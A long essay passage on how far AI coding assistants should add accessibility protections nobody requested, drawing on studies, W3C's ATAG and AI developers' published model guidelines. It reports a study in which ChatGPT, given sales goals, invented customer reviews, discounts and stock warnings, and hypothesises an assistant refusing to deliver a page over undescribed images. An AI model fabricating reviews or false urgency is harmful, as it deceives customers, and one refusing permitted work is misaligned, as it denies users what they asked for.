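The formative study gives a rough idea of how much more code there may be to read. Participants changed 13.28 lines on average with Copilot and 10.41 without it, about 28% more. But results varied widely between participants, and the figures don't separate requested lines from unrequested ones. They are weak evidence that assistance makes edits larger, and they don't measure how often today's agents go beyond their instructions.

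There is better evidence that well-meant additions can be wrong. The agents in the 90-site experiment probably added the mismatched button names to help screen-reader users, and Suh and colleagues' instruction to follow WCAG sometimes made the code worse.

Review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but the participants who pasted Copilot's suggestions without filling in the placeholders did little reviewing. This makes the problem with additions worse. Each addition takes a careful author time to check, and if the author is careless, any mistakes in it go straight to readers.

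Authors know things that an assistant doesn't. A baker may have already tested their web page's shade of caramel on the shop sign, or may need the landlord's approval before publishing a description of the building. An assistant that changes the page without being asked can undo a trade-off it didn't know about.

Adding unrequested protections also means presuming what the author wants. The claim that "the author would want this if they knew about it" is hard to disprove, and it would justify a cookie notice, a Welsh translation or a page of allergy warnings about as easily as it justifies alt text. To limit this, an assistant would have to tie each addition to something firmer, such as a duty that binds the author or a purpose the author has stated. Labels on the order form pass that test because the baker wants orders. The Welsh translation might not, unless the bakery is somewhere Welsh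 is widely spoken, such as Bangor.

These objections are strongest when an assistant edits existing work, because the author already has their own version and every departure from the request shows up as a change to it. Even CodeA11y, which Mowar and colleagues later built to give developers accessible code without their asking, limits its extra fixes to faults relevant to the current conversation.

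A new page is different because there is no earlier version to leave alone. The baker never asked for caramel text on white. The assistant had to pick a color, and dark brown would have been no more of an imposition. Leaving a protection out is as much the assistant's choice as putting it in, and the author has approved neither. The objection still applies to additions that state facts in the author's name, such as the prices in the chalkboard's alt text, because those can be false.

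### Four requests that are harder to read

Suppose the baker writes, "Mock up three order pages so I can show my sister tonight." The only readers are the baker and the sister, and there is no service to consumers yet, so the legal argument doesn't apply. Carefully describing nine stock photos would be wasted effort, and the baker would very likely choose to leave the descriptions out if asked. Real buttons and connected labels take no longer to write than the inaccessible versions, so the assistant may as well use them.

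A day later, the baker likes the second mock-up and publishes it. The baker's silence about accessibility in a mock-up meant for a sister isn't evidence of what the baker wants for customers. An assistant that helps with the publishing should treat it as a new request and look at the accessibility gaps again. To make those gaps easy to find, it is safer to leave the `alt` attribute out of a prototype than to include an empty one, because checkers report a missing attribute but usually accept an empty one.

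An artist asks for a web page on which a poem about memory fades until the words are barely visible. The artist hasn't mentioned contrast or accessibility, but anyone who understands the request knows that the low contrast is deliberate and that darkening the text would ruin the piece. The European Union makes a closely similar exception for changes that would alter the basic nature of a service. Its accessibility requirements apply "only to the extent" that they don't cause such an alteration. The exhibition's opening hours and the ticket button aren't part of the poem, so they can still have ordinary dark text.

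The poem can also be real text, which a screen reader can speak, but it isn't obvious that it should be. If the artist wants everyone to struggle for the words, a clear synthetic voice gives blind visitors a different work from the one sighted visitors get. Perhaps the voice should fade as well. Only the artist can decide this, and it would be odd for an assistant to choose either option by default.

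With a fixed brand colour, the main thing is to work out exactly what the author has fixed. "Our colour is #CC9966" establishes the caramel but doesn't establish that the opening hours should be caramel on white, which has a contrast ratio of about 2.5:1. Caramel has a luminance of 0.366, so black text on a caramel panel has a ratio of

(0.366 + 0.05) / (0 + 0.05) = 8.3

That passes the strictest WCAG contrast threshold, 7:1, and the page looks more like the brand than before. Many apparent conflicts between branding and contrast can probably be solved in a similar way.

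"Keep the caramel text" is a narrower instruction. It rules out dark brown letters, but caramel letters on a black background have the same 8.3:1 ratio. A black background would change the look of the whole page, and the baker might hate it. So the assistant has reason to show the baker this option, but shouldn't go ahead with it just because the instruction technically permits it. If the baker then says "caramel on white, please", the baker has weighed the alternative and is no longer silent on the matter.

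Finally, the baker says, "No alt text." This explicitly rules out the protection, so an assistant that adds a description anyway is overriding the baker. Whether it may refuse to continue is a separate question. The instruction is still less clear than it sounds. The baker may think that alt text appears as a caption under the photo. They may distrust an AI's reading of the prices and plan to write the descriptions themselves. Or they may believe that all the pictures are decorative, like the swirl in the corner, when the chalkboard is not.

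When a baker asks for no alt text on a photo of a chalkboard price list, the assistant still has to choose between leaving the attribute out and writing `alt=""`. The empty attribute makes screen readers skip the photo as decorative, though the baker may never have decided that it is. Leaving the attribute out is closer to the request and hides less from customers. The assistant could also suggest typing the prices under the photo, which would serve blind customers well and which the baker hasn't ruled out.

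## Whether assistants owe anything to readers outside the conversation

The legal argument leaves out the blind customers of a bakery that the law exempts. An argument that includes those customers has to start with them. A simple version has four premises:

1. Readers bear the cost of a missing protection and have no say in the matter.
2. The assistant writes the details that the author left open, so it sets some default whatever it does.
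3. A protective default often costs the author little.
4. Someone who has to choose between two options that suit the author about equally well should choose the one that is better for other people.

If all four premises are true, the assistant should usually choose the protective default. The argument needs the last premise, even if it seems too obvious to write down, because it is the only moral claim. The other three only describe the situation, so they can't establish on their own what the assistant should do.

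The order button on the baker's website is the easiest case. A clickable `<div>` may stop someone who uses voice control from ordering a cake, and a real `<button>` has no downside for the baker, so it would be strange to pick the `<div>`.

The chalkboard's alt text and the caramel lettering are harder cases, and the argument covers them only while the burden on the baker stays small. The argument also concerns defaults, so it doesn't require an assistant to overrule a baker who has said "No alt text."

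### What ChatGPT added to a shoe shop

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, provide good evidence that an assistant makes choices rather than only turning a request into code. They studied deceptive design, which means interface features that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a false countdown to the end of a sale.

Twenty people used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to build web pages for a fictitious company that sells a sneaker called "The Schu". Half made a product catalogue and the other half a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then asked for two rounds of improvements towards a business goal, such as selling more of the company's own shoe. The researchers kept only sessions with neutral prompts, which couldn't mention an interface element such as a button, an operation such as highlighting, or a word such as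 "force".

Six of the 20 first drafts contained deceptive design. After two rounds of improvements, all 20 pages did, with an average of five deceptive patterns and a maximum of nine. The final pages included 18 discounts, 11 sets of testimonials, 11 limited-time messages and seven low-stock warnings, all of which ChatGPT had made up, since the shop had no customers and no stock.

ChatGPT often explained the psychology behind its changes, but it came close to a warning only once, when it told a participant that a pre-ticked newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions".

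The figure of 20 out of 20 depends on a broad definition of deception. Krauß and colleagues counted listing the company's own shoe first, or displaying it more prominently than other brands, as a deceptive pattern, though most shops do the same in their windows. A discount is also fake only if the shop doesn't honour it. But an invented customer review is deceptive on any definition, and no participant in the counted sessions had explicitly asked for one.

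Fourteen of the first drafts had no deceptive design, so ChatGPT mostly started to manipulate customers after participants gave it a sales target. ChatGPT chose how to meet that target, which is enough for the second premise.

Afterwards, 17 of the 20 participants said that the person who wrote the prompts should answer for the consequences, which is how people usually think about tools. But when the researchers asked directly about the morality of the pages, only four participants criticised them for things like fake reviews or false urgency. The participants knew the shop wasn't real, which may have made them less critical. Still, a rule that makes the prompt writer solely responsible protects customers only if the prompt writer notices the problem.

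### Whether newer models still do this

Krauß and colleagues also gave five participants' prompts to two other models. The final pages had a total of 30 deceptive patterns for ChatGPT, 22 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This comparison is unfair to ChatGPT, because the researchers had picked three of the five sessions for ChatGPT's high counts. Gemini also sometimes proposed changes and then didn't make them.

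In a larger test of somewhat newer models, *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 generate 1,080 components of online shops, such as shopping carts, deal banners and membership forms. A third of the prompts listed business goals (for example, "Maximize sales and revenue"), a third listed principles of usable design, and a third were neutral. Four interaction designers checked every component by hand.

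At least one deceptive design appeared in 55.8% of the components. Mentioning business goals in the prompt raised the rate by 15.8 percentage points over the neutral prompt, and mentioning usability principles lowered it by 5.8. Since the three groups were the same size, the rates work out to about 68% with business goals, 47% with usability principles, and 52% with the neutral prompt, which mentioned nobody's interests.

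Some of these problems look more like unfinished work than tricks. The designers penalized carts with no way to remove an item and product ratings shown without the number of reviews. A remove button is a good example of an unrequested protection, because the customer needs it but the shop owner didn't mention it. However, the models were writing isolated components without the code that makes a page interactive, and a complete shop might have had fewer of these problems.

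In a follow-up with 216 more components, a prompt that included human values worked better than an explicit instruction to avoid deceptive design. Similarly, Suh and colleagues found that telling a model to follow WCAG didn't reliably help.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so neither study shows what a current assistant would do. Newer models may have stopped inventing reviews, or they may have become better at persuasion. The argument holds either way, because even an assistant that builds an honest shop makes choices that the shop's author left open.

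### "It works for me"

The most natural objection comes from the baker, who pays for the assistant and expects it to be on their side. People benefit a lot from loyal helpers. A lawyer who gave the other side's interests equal weight would be of little use, and so would an assistant that treated every request as a negotiation between its user and the public.

But loyalty only rules out helping other people when that conflicts with helping the client. An estate agent showing a house for a seller shouldn't tell a buyer the lowest price the seller would accept, but can still warn the buyer about a loose step. The warning does the seller almost no harm, and no sensible seller would call it a betrayal. Choosing a real button is like mentioning the step. The fourth premise covers only options that suit the author about equally well, so a loyal assistant can accept it. When they don't, as with a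 colour the baker loves, this argument doesn't determine what the assistant should do.

A better version of the objection is about predictability. If an assistant sometimes acts for other people, the baker can't be sure what else it has done for them. Even if the assistant means well, the baker needs to know its defaults in advance or be able to find out what it added.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues in a group led from Google DeepMind, offers a broader account of loyalty. It treats alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. An assistant that invents reviews for a shop owner favours the owner over the public. One that refused to hand over a page until the baker had described every decorative swirl would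 favour the public over the baker. If it refused mainly to spare its developer bad publicity, it would favour the developer over the baker.

This account explains why an assistant's obligations can't consist only of loyalty to the user, and it allows for cases where the public's interests outweigh the user's. It is less useful for deciding individual cases, because the answer depends almost entirely on how one interprets "disproportionately", and two people who accept the account could still disagree about the caramel.

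### "Nobody asked it to speak for customers"

Readers didn't choose the assistant to represent them, and it may represent them badly. For example, an assistant trying to help blind customers might write three sentences describing a decorative swirl, which a screen-reader user then has to listen to. Customers can also act for themselves by complaining to the baker or buying their bread elsewhere.

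However, complaints come after publication, and only from people who know that something is missing. If the chalkboard photo has an empty `alt` attribute, a blind customer won't know that it shows a price list. Someone who can't use the order form may leave without telling the baker why.

An assistant doesn't need to be appointed to represent readers in order to avoid hurting them, just as a driver doesn't need to represent pedestrians to brake for them. The objection is right that bargaining on readers' behalf is different. An assistant can choose a real HTML button on its own, but it has no mandate to press the baker for a large-print menu because customers deserve one. For the choices it can make on its own, a published standard such as WCAG is a better guide to what readers need than the assistant's guess.

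### "Every bakery will look the same"

A popular assistant with a bad idea could spoil millions of websites, while a web designer with the same idea would spoil only a few. The assistant's good ideas could also make websites all look alike. The worry about bad ideas is realistic, since the agents in the 90-site experiment put mismatched names on controls in 36 sites, probably while trying to help.

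But the effects of leaving protections out spread just as widely. All 90 of those sites had text with too little contrast. Popularity makes an assistant's choice of default more important, but it doesn't show which default is better.

Authors easily spot an unwanted change to how a page looks, but they rarely spot a barrier that affects somebody else. Suppose 1,000 bakers send the same request for a web page, and 20 of them care about having caramel text. If the assistant defaults to dark brown, those 20 will see the wrong colour and can ask for caramel. If it defaults to caramel, the other 980 will publish pages that some customers can't read, and most of those bakers will never find out.

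The same reasoning counts against defaults that authors can't see or check. If the assistant misreads the prices on 50 of the 1,000 chalkboards, few of those bakers will notice the error in the alt text. The scale of these systems is therefore a stronger reason to adopt defaults that developers can test beforehand and authors can easily reverse than to adopt defaults that require the assistant to guess facts.

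### "It's never just one small thing"

Protections that each take little time can together take up an afternoon. A baker might not mind checking one description, but could reasonably mind checking ten and then reading notes about colours and keyboard access.

A rough calculation helps here. Suppose it takes the baker two minutes to check the chalkboard's alt text, 500 people visit the page, and one visitor in 200 uses a screen reader. That is 2.5 people on average. If each of them would otherwise spend five minutes phoning the shop for the prices, the check saves 2.5 × 5 = 12.5 minutes. On a page with 20 visitors it saves half a minute on average, which isn't worth two minutes of the baker's time. (These numbers are also invented, and counting minutes ignores how it feels to be the only customer who has to phone.)

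If each of ten checks saves more time than it takes, then so do all ten together, so the total time is not a problem in itself. The objection still holds for two other reasons. All of the work falls on one person, who may get little in return. That person's attention is also limited, so the baker may read the first three descriptions carefully and approve the next seven without looking. Those seven would then take some of the baker's time without making the page more reliable.

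The best reply is that many protections don't need the author's attention. An assistant can connect a label to its field without asking the baker to decide anything, but the baker does have to decide a price. If the assistant asks only about things like prices, it can add many protections while taking up little of the author's attention.

### Harming readers and failing to help them

Most people think it's worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. Leaving out a protection can look like either, depending on the comparison. The blind customer couldn't order online before the bakery had a web page and still can't, so in one sense the page has made nobody worse off. But if the baker stops answering the phone because "it's all on the website now", the page has made this customer worse off.

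The cases run from clear harm to a clear lack of benefit:

| What the assistant does | Effect on the reader |
| --- | --- |
| Invents a customer review | Misleads the reader into buying |
| Puts `alt=""` on the chalkboard photo | Hides the fact that there are prices to ask about |
| Writes a clickable `<div>` in place of a button | Creates a barrier for keyboard and voice users |
| Leaves the `alt` attribute out | Gives the reader no prices, but often a sign that there is an image |
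| Doesn't offer a Welsh translation | Leaves the reader as they were |

The assistant wrote the clickable `<div>` that keeps the customer out, so it did more than fail to help. Even someone who thinks assistants owe readers no favours should object to that. Leaving out the translation puts nothing in the reader's way, so there is much less reason to provide one that nobody requested.

Comparing harms and benefits also leaves out fairness. The baker has opened an online shop to the public, and some people can't use it. They can reasonably complain even if they are no worse off than they were last year. But their complaint is mainly against the baker, who runs the shop. The assistant has the smaller responsibility of not causing the baker to exclude people by accident.

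Unrequested protections for readers are usually not paternalistic, although authors sometimes call them that. Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. An assistant would be paternalistic if it refused to make the baker's page because running a bakery is stressful. When it labels the order form, it is protecting customers, not the baker. The baker can still object that it's their page and their decision, but that decision also affects customers.

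The assistant's explanation can still be paternalistic. If it says it darkened the text to save the baker from a lawsuit, it is managing risks that the baker may prefer to manage personally. A lecture on inclusion would be annoying because it implies the baker has bad values, when the baker has probably just never heard of contrast ratios.

### Engineers and editors

Some professions have long had rules for members whose work for a client affects other people. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first, and also requires engineers to be faithful agents of their clients. If a client overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the client and, where appropriate, an outside authority.

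So a profession can combine loyalty to clients with duties to strangers without losing its clients, as engineering does. The Association for Computing Machinery's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018) applies more directly to the bakery page. Under that code, computing professionals should make technology as inclusive and accessible as possible, and failing to design for accessibility may count as unfair discrimination. A human developer who followed the code would give the baker a working button without being asked.

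An engineer's power to go over a client's head doesn't extend to assistants, because faint opening hours mostly cause annoyance, far less harm than a collapsed bridge that kills people. An engineer can also visit the site and question the client for weeks, and can lose a licence for bad work. An assistant often knows only one sentence about the project, so it has less reason than an engineer does to trust its own judgement when the author disagrees.

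Editors have a more useful rule for everyday cases. *The Chicago Manual of Style*, a standard American guide, lets a writer who quotes a modern published text correct an obvious typing error without comment. Odd spellings in quotations from older works and manuscripts generally stay, because they may interest the reader. In an author's own manuscript, editors usually fix the commas themselves but ask the author about any change that might alter the meaning or any fact that looks wrong.

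A missing form label is like a comma error, which an editor would correct. A smudged price is like a doubtful fact, so an editor would usually ask, "Is the rye £4.50 or £9.50?" The fading in the artist's poem may be intentional, like an apparent mistake in an old manuscript.

Authors can usually check an editor's "silent" corrections before publication because they get the edited manuscript back, but the baker doesn't read the code that the assistant returns. An assistant that follows the editor's rule therefore also has to let the baker review its changes, in a form that a baker can follow.

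### What AI developers tell their models to do

Among the documents AI companies publish on how their models should behave, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) discusses third parties the most. Anthropic uses it in training its Claude models. It distinguishes the people Claude acts for, such as users, from people whose interests Claude should only take into account. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

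For cases where users' wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". The comparison works well for the 40-person bakery chain, which has a legal standard to meet, but less well for the exempt bakery, because a contractor doesn't usually add a ramp that neither the building code nor the client requires.

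The constitution also holds "uninstructed" behaviour, which nobody explicitly requested, to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. This seems to support the second premise, since nobody requested caramel text or a clickable `<div>`. But the higher standard applies equally to unrequested additions, such as a wrong price that Claude invents in the alt text. The constitution generally treats direct harm as worse than harm that comes about through another person's free choice. The baker decides whether to publish, so much of the harm from an inaccessible page is of the less serious kind.

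Claude should consider a user's deeper goals and the background standards that a user might never think to mention, and should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, if a user asks Claude to fix a bug and Claude notices others, it should point them out "but not necessarily fix" them. For existing work, this favours telling the author about an accessibility fault over repairing it unasked. The example doesn't cover a page that Claude writes from scratch.

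Askell and colleagues also warn against unnecessary caveats, lectures and clarifying questions. They suggest imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them, which is the same exercise as the 1,000 bakers. Their list of values for Claude to weigh includes equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups, but it doesn't mention accessibility by name. It also doesn't specify how much readers must benefit to justify a given inconvenience to an author.

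The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Downstream readers give the model no instructions, so they have no place in this ranking. The spec covers them through a general aim of preventing "serious harm to users or others". A fake safety certificate might well count as serious harm, but a missing label on a cake-order form probably wouldn't.

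One of OpenAI's broader commitments is not to allow people to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", but this probably doesn't require assistants to add alt text. Millions of inaccessible pages would exclude many people, but the phrase appears alongside manipulation and attacks on civic participation, which suggests that OpenAI means deliberate exclusion.

The more useful part of the Model Spec is its lowest level of authority, the guidelines, which are defaults that a user can override implicitly through context. In OpenAI's example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. An accessibility default would fit well at this level. Text would normally be dark, and a request for a poem that fades from view would override that without any discussion of contrast ratios. OpenAI also argues that written defaults make a model more predictable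 than leaving it to work out each answer from general principles. That would help with the baker's worry about not knowing what else the assistant has done.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model working as an agent should fill in the details a request leaves open, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. This doesn't settle whether the model's choices should favour readers when the user has no preference.

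Microsoft released a draft code for its own models for public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the code's main aim as keeping humans in control, and Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027. Keeping humans in control doesn't settle how an assistant should treat readers, because the human in control of the bakery page is the baker. But it is a reason to prefer additions that the baker can see and undo.

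## How the authoring-tool standard divides work between tool and author

The AI developers' documents do not specify which protections an assistant should supply on its own and which it should leave to the author. Makers of web-editing software have long faced the same choice, and W3C's *Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines (ATAG) 2.0* (2015) addresses it in detail. Part A covers the tool's own interface, which should be usable by a blind author, for example. Part B covers what the tool produces for other people.

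ATAG defines an authoring tool as any application that people can use "to create or modify web content for use by other people". Its examples include software that generates pages from templates, scripts or typed commands, so an assistant that writes the bakery page clearly fits this definition. The standard doesn't apply when the same assistant lays out a printed menu, because ATAG covers only web content.

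The rules come from a committee's agreement, not from experiments on how authors behave, and no developer has to claim conformance. They are still useful here because the committee had to decide, for each protection, what a tool may do without its author.

### Who is responsible for which part of the page

ATAG distinguishes *author-generated content*, for which authors are fully responsible, from *automatically generated content*, for which the software is responsible. A page can contain both, and so can a single item on it. For example, an author who types a form label is responsible for the words but not for the code around them.

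On the bakery page, the baker supplied the chalkboard photo and the assistant wrote all the code. If the label "Pick-up date" isn't linked to its input box, that is the tool's fault under ATAG, even though the baker published the page.

The chalkboard photo is harder to classify because the baker chose it, but the assistant wrote the `<img>` element that puts it on the page. ATAG's guideline on alt text (B.2.3) applies when the author specifies an image. If the tool adds an image on its own, such as a stock photo of a croissant, the rules for automatically generated content apply instead.

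W3C's *Implementing ATAG 2.0* (2015), the official explanation of the standard, describes a close parallel in which people upload photos to an online album and the software builds the pages that display them. W3C treats those pages as automatically generated, but expects the software to prompt users for alt text it can't write itself. The most sensible reading is that both sets of rules apply to the bakery, so the assistant is responsible for the page as a whole but still needs the baker's input on the alt text for the baker's own photo.

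These definitions are also hard to apply to language models. ATAG attributes automatic content to "developer-programmed functionality", which fits a toolbar button that always produces the same code. No developer programmed the caramel text for this bakery, and the baker's prompt didn't mention it. Still, it seems right to attribute the caramel text to the tool, because the developer, unlike the baker, can change what the model does by default.

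### Four ways to handle generated content

Criterion B.1.1.2 covers content that a tool generates while the author is present. The tool has to do at least one of four things:

| Option | W3C's example | On the bakery page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Produce accessible content without the author's input | A "bold" button that writes the proper code | The assistant connects each label to its field |
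| (b) Prompt the author for missing information | The photo album | "What are the prices on the board?" |
| (c) Check the result automatically | A checker that highlights faults as people type | The assistant runs a checker and shows the baker the faults |
| (d) Suggest that the author run a check | A message recommending the tool's checking wizard | "Check this page for accessibility before you publish it" |

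The baker has no accessibility work to do under option (a) and all of it under option (d). An assistant could build the order form from clickable `<div>` elements and still meet this criterion just by recommending an accessibility check. W3C allows the weaker options because the author is there to help and because questions during a task may disrupt the work.

Other criteria give option (d) some substance. The tool must provide a check for every WCAG criterion that the author could break with it, explain how to decide whether something is a fault, and show where the suspected fault is. It must also suggest a repair for each fault that its checks can detect. But written instructions are enough for both checking and repair, and a baker who has never heard of keyboard focus may struggle to use them.

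The agents in the 90-site experiment would have struggled to meet even this criterion. Every site had low-contrast text, so none satisfied option (a) at Level AA, and no agent ran an accessibility check, which rules out option (c). The agents could have passed only by asking the author for information or recommending a check.

ATAG exempts tools from this criterion when authors prevent an accessible result, for example by ignoring prompts, answering them wrongly or turning features off. So if the assistant asks for the prices and the baker ignores the question, the tool is exempt. This is fair to the developer but doesn't help the blind customer.

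The rules are stricter when a tool works on an existing page. If the baker asks an assistant to tidy up code without changing its structure, the assistant has to keep all the accessibility information in the original. A tool that restructures the page, for example by turning a table into a list, may instead warn the author about possible losses or offer a check. A tool has to keep alt text in any conversion that keeps the image, as long as the new format has a place for it. A tool can follow these rules without guessing what the author wants, since someone already added the labels and descriptions.

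All of this refers to WCAG 2.0, published in 2008. WCAG 2.1 later added the rule against mismatched button names, so an assistant could satisfy every part of ATAG and still produce buttons with mismatched names.

### Alt text needs the author's approval

Criterion B.2.3.2 sets conditions for tools that repair missing alt text. It doesn't require them to try. If a tool does try, it has to meet three conditions:

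- (a) It doesn't use generic text such as "image" or irrelevant text such as a file name.
- (b) During an authoring session, the author can accept, modify or reject the text before the tool inserts it.
- (c) If the tool makes the repair after a session has ended, it points out the new text in the next session, and the author can accept, modify or reject it.

The repair criterion seems to cover an assistant that drafts alt text for a new page, because W3C includes the case of a tool that suggests a description when the author first inserts a photo from an archive. Neither tool is repairing anything in the everyday sense.

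Condition (a) protects readers from authors who don't know what alt text is for and might approve "board.jpg". It does less for AI output, because a language model rarely writes anything so empty. Suppose the bakery page also has a photo of a woman with a loaf. The model might write "Smiling woman holding a round sourdough loaf", which is specific and accurate but nearly useless if the baker included the photo to introduce Maria, who owns the shop. Condition (a) allows this text, so readers depend mostly on the author's approval. Approval helps only if authors read the drafts carefully, and researchers have since tested whether they do in experiments with drafted alt text.

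The working group's emails show that it meant to stop tools from making repairs during a session without the author's knowledge. An earlier draft dealt only with alt text that a tool "suggests". Richards (2013), one of the standard's editors, wanted the new wording to go further because a rule about prompts alone would "allow automatic insertions of junk without user knowledge". Richards gave two examples of failure. One tool shows the author an alt text field already filled with "Image", and the other puts "Image" straight into the code without showing a field.

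In the emails, Alex Li of Microsoft also complained that the earlier draft made it sound like bad practice for tools to suggest alt text, and the group reworded it. The published explanation calls image processing less reliable than a person at describing images, but encourages progress in the technology.

### When the author isn't there

The wording of condition (c) causes a problem because it requires that authors have the chance to accept, modify or reject the text "prior to insertion in the content". Read literally, this means a tool may prepare alt text while the author is away but must wait for approval before inserting it.

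The official explanation contradicts this. W3C reasons that because the author is absent, the tool can insert the text without approval, as long as it points it out if the author returns. In one example, a social network labels a photo with its album name and location, then highlights the label the next time the author logs in.

Under the literal interpretation, readers get no description of the photo until the author comes back to add one, which may never happen. Under the other interpretation, they get the software's description immediately, even if it is wrong.

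Formally, the standard's wording takes precedence, since the explanation is only guidance. But the explanation is probably closer to what the group intended. In the version of condition (c) that Richards proposed in May 2013, authors could accept, modify or reject the repairs, and the words "prior to insertion" appeared only in condition (b). Perhaps someone later copied the phrase into (c) to make the two conditions match, though that is a guess.

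The group had good reason to worry about unapproved text. In an email about an earlier draft, Richards (2009) warned that automatic repairs could cause accessibility checkers to treat alt text as written or approved by a person, and readers to assume that it was. If a tool fills in "chalkboard outside a shop", checkers stop reporting the photo, and no one is reminded to add the prices. A blind customer who hears "rye £9.50" can't tell whether the baker set that price or software misread the board.

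Richards therefore preferred to leave simple repairs, such as reading out a file name, to browsers and screen readers, which can indicate that the text was generated automatically. An authoring tool should step in when it has information that the reader's software lacks, such as that a photo is the author's profile picture. The draft also allowed for tools that analyse the image itself. Richards wanted tools to mark text as automatically generated wherever the web format provides a way to do so. The ordinary `alt` attribute doesn't, though HTML's long dispute over compulsory alt text produced a marker for tools that can't obtain a description.

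This reasoning still holds. If a customer's own screen reader can describe photos, a generic description from the assistant adds little. The assistant can write a more useful one if the baker has told it what the photo is for.

Suppose the baker sets up an agent to publish a new photo of the chalkboard at six every morning. The authoring session ends when the baker closes the chat, but under ATAG the tool is still responsible for what it generates afterwards. Under criterion B.1.1.1, the baker must at least be able to specify that this content be accessible. The official explanation again goes further than the rule and describes accessible output as the expected default.

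Under the literal version of condition (c), the agent would publish the photo without alt text until the baker approves some, so blind customers would get no prices when people are buying bread. Under the lenient version, the agent could publish its own reading of the prices and list it for the baker to check later, but someone might order rye at the wrong price before then.

It would be better to deal with this when setting up the task, while the baker is still present. The agent could ask the baker to send the prices as text with each photo. If that is too much trouble, the baker could agree to let the agent read the board and begin the alt text with "Automatic reading, please confirm prices". This isn't quite what ATAG requires, because the baker approves the method and not each description. But it tells customers that the prices were read automatically, although a checker would still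 count the alt text as present.

A coding agent may work for an hour while the baker makes dough. The baker can still step in, so the session hasn't ended, and condition (b) requires approval before the agent inserts its drafts. If the agent writes them into an unpublished file and lists them at the end, it breaks the rule as written but still serves its purpose, because no reader has seen the drafts yet. For agents, it makes more sense to require approval before publication than before insertion.

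### On by default, with an off switch

Guideline B.4.1 covers the features that help authors make accessible content, such as checks and prompts. At Level A, these features must be on by default, and authors who turn them off must be able to turn them back on. At Level AA, the tool must also warn authors who turn a feature off that their content may become less accessible. The features must be at least as prominent as those for spelling, grammar or code errors.

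W3C illustrates this with a mock-up of a settings page. The preselected options include checking as the author types, prompting when the author leaves a field blank, and "Auto-correct when possible". A second mock-up shows the warning, which explains what the author has just turned off, mentions that accessibility is a legal requirement in some places, and asks whether to proceed, with the choices "Yes", "No" and "Cancel".

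So the author makes the final decision, and the tool may make sure the decision is informed. When the baker says "No alt text", the equivalent is for the assistant to say in one short sentence who will miss the prices, then write the page without alt text. ATAG's warning applies when an author switches off a feature, not whenever an image lacks a description, so it gives an assistant no reason to repeat the point nine times.

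A menu setting stays visible, but a standing instruction such as "never bother me about accessibility" can stay in an assistant's memory long after the baker has forgotten typing it for a mock-up. If the assistant acts on that instruction months later, it should probably mention it once so that the baker can change it.

### Levels of automation

Two appendices to the official explanation describe how much of the work a tool can take over. Neither is binding. They separate finding a fault from repairing it, and describe three levels for each:

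| Level | Finding the fault | Repairing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | The tool asks whether the document contains words in another language | The tool gives the instruction "Add 'alt' attribute", and the author writes it |
| Semi-automated | The tool finds an image and asks whether it needs a longer description | The tool suggests alt text, and the author accepts it or types something else |
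| Automated | The tool lists every image with no `alt` attribute | The tool replaces all blinking text with other styling |

W3C discourages manual checks when software could do them, because people make mistakes. It also describes manual repair as the slowest and most error-prone kind. Automated repair usually suits syntax errors or repetitive faults, and semi-automated repair suits faults that involve meaning.

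In the blinking-text example, the tool announces the change and offers an "undo" button, so the repair is disclosed. But according to the appendix, some automated repairs might need no notification. ATAG therefore accepts silent repair of some faults in a page's code, but not of alt text when the author is present (B.2.3.2).

The right answer for a *mechanical repair* follows from the page and the accessibility standard, while a *meaning-dependent repair* needs a fact or a purpose that the author knows. Editors make the same distinction when they fix commas themselves but ask the author about doubtful facts.

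AI has moved some repairs from the author to the tool. In the 2015 mock-up for foreign words, the tool only prompted the author to look for them. A language model can now find "pain au levain" in the bakery's text and mark it as French, so that a screen reader uses French pronunciation. Better models will probably take over more of these repairs, but they still can't recover a purpose that the author has never mentioned.

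### Three repairs on the bakery page

The easiest repair is to a note under the order form, "Order by noon for next-day pick-up", which the assistant has set in pale grey, #999999, on white. All three colour values of a grey are the same, so its luminance is just the converted value of any one of them, here 0.319. The contrast ratio is

1.05 / (0.319 + 0.05) = 2.85

which is too low. To find the palest grey that passes, set the ratio to 4.5 and solve for the luminance:

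L = 1.05 / 4.5 − 0.05 = 0.1833

Then reverse the conversion:

c = 1.055 × 0.1833^(1/2.4) − 0.055 = 0.4653

Multiplying by 255 gives 118.7. Rounding up would make the grey slightly too pale, so the answer is 118, which is 76 in hexadecimal, the notation web colours use. The new grey, #767676, has a contrast ratio of 4.54:1. The next lighter grey, #777777, has a ratio of 4.48:1 and fails.

An assistant can find and repair this fault without asking anyone. The caramel text of the opening hours is harder to fix, because several colour schemes would pass and the formula can't determine which one suits a bakery. The assistant can pick one in a first draft, but should offer the options if the baker has already seen and liked the caramel.

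The second repair is to the order form, where a box with no proper label sits next to the words "Pick-up date". The assistant can connect the two, and if it wrote the form itself, it already knows what every box is for. With an older form the baker supplies, it may guess wrong. A box beside "Date" might be for the pick-up date or the date of the party, and a box beside "Ref." might be for almost anything. A wrong label is worse than asking an awkward question, because a blind customer will confidently type the wrong thing.

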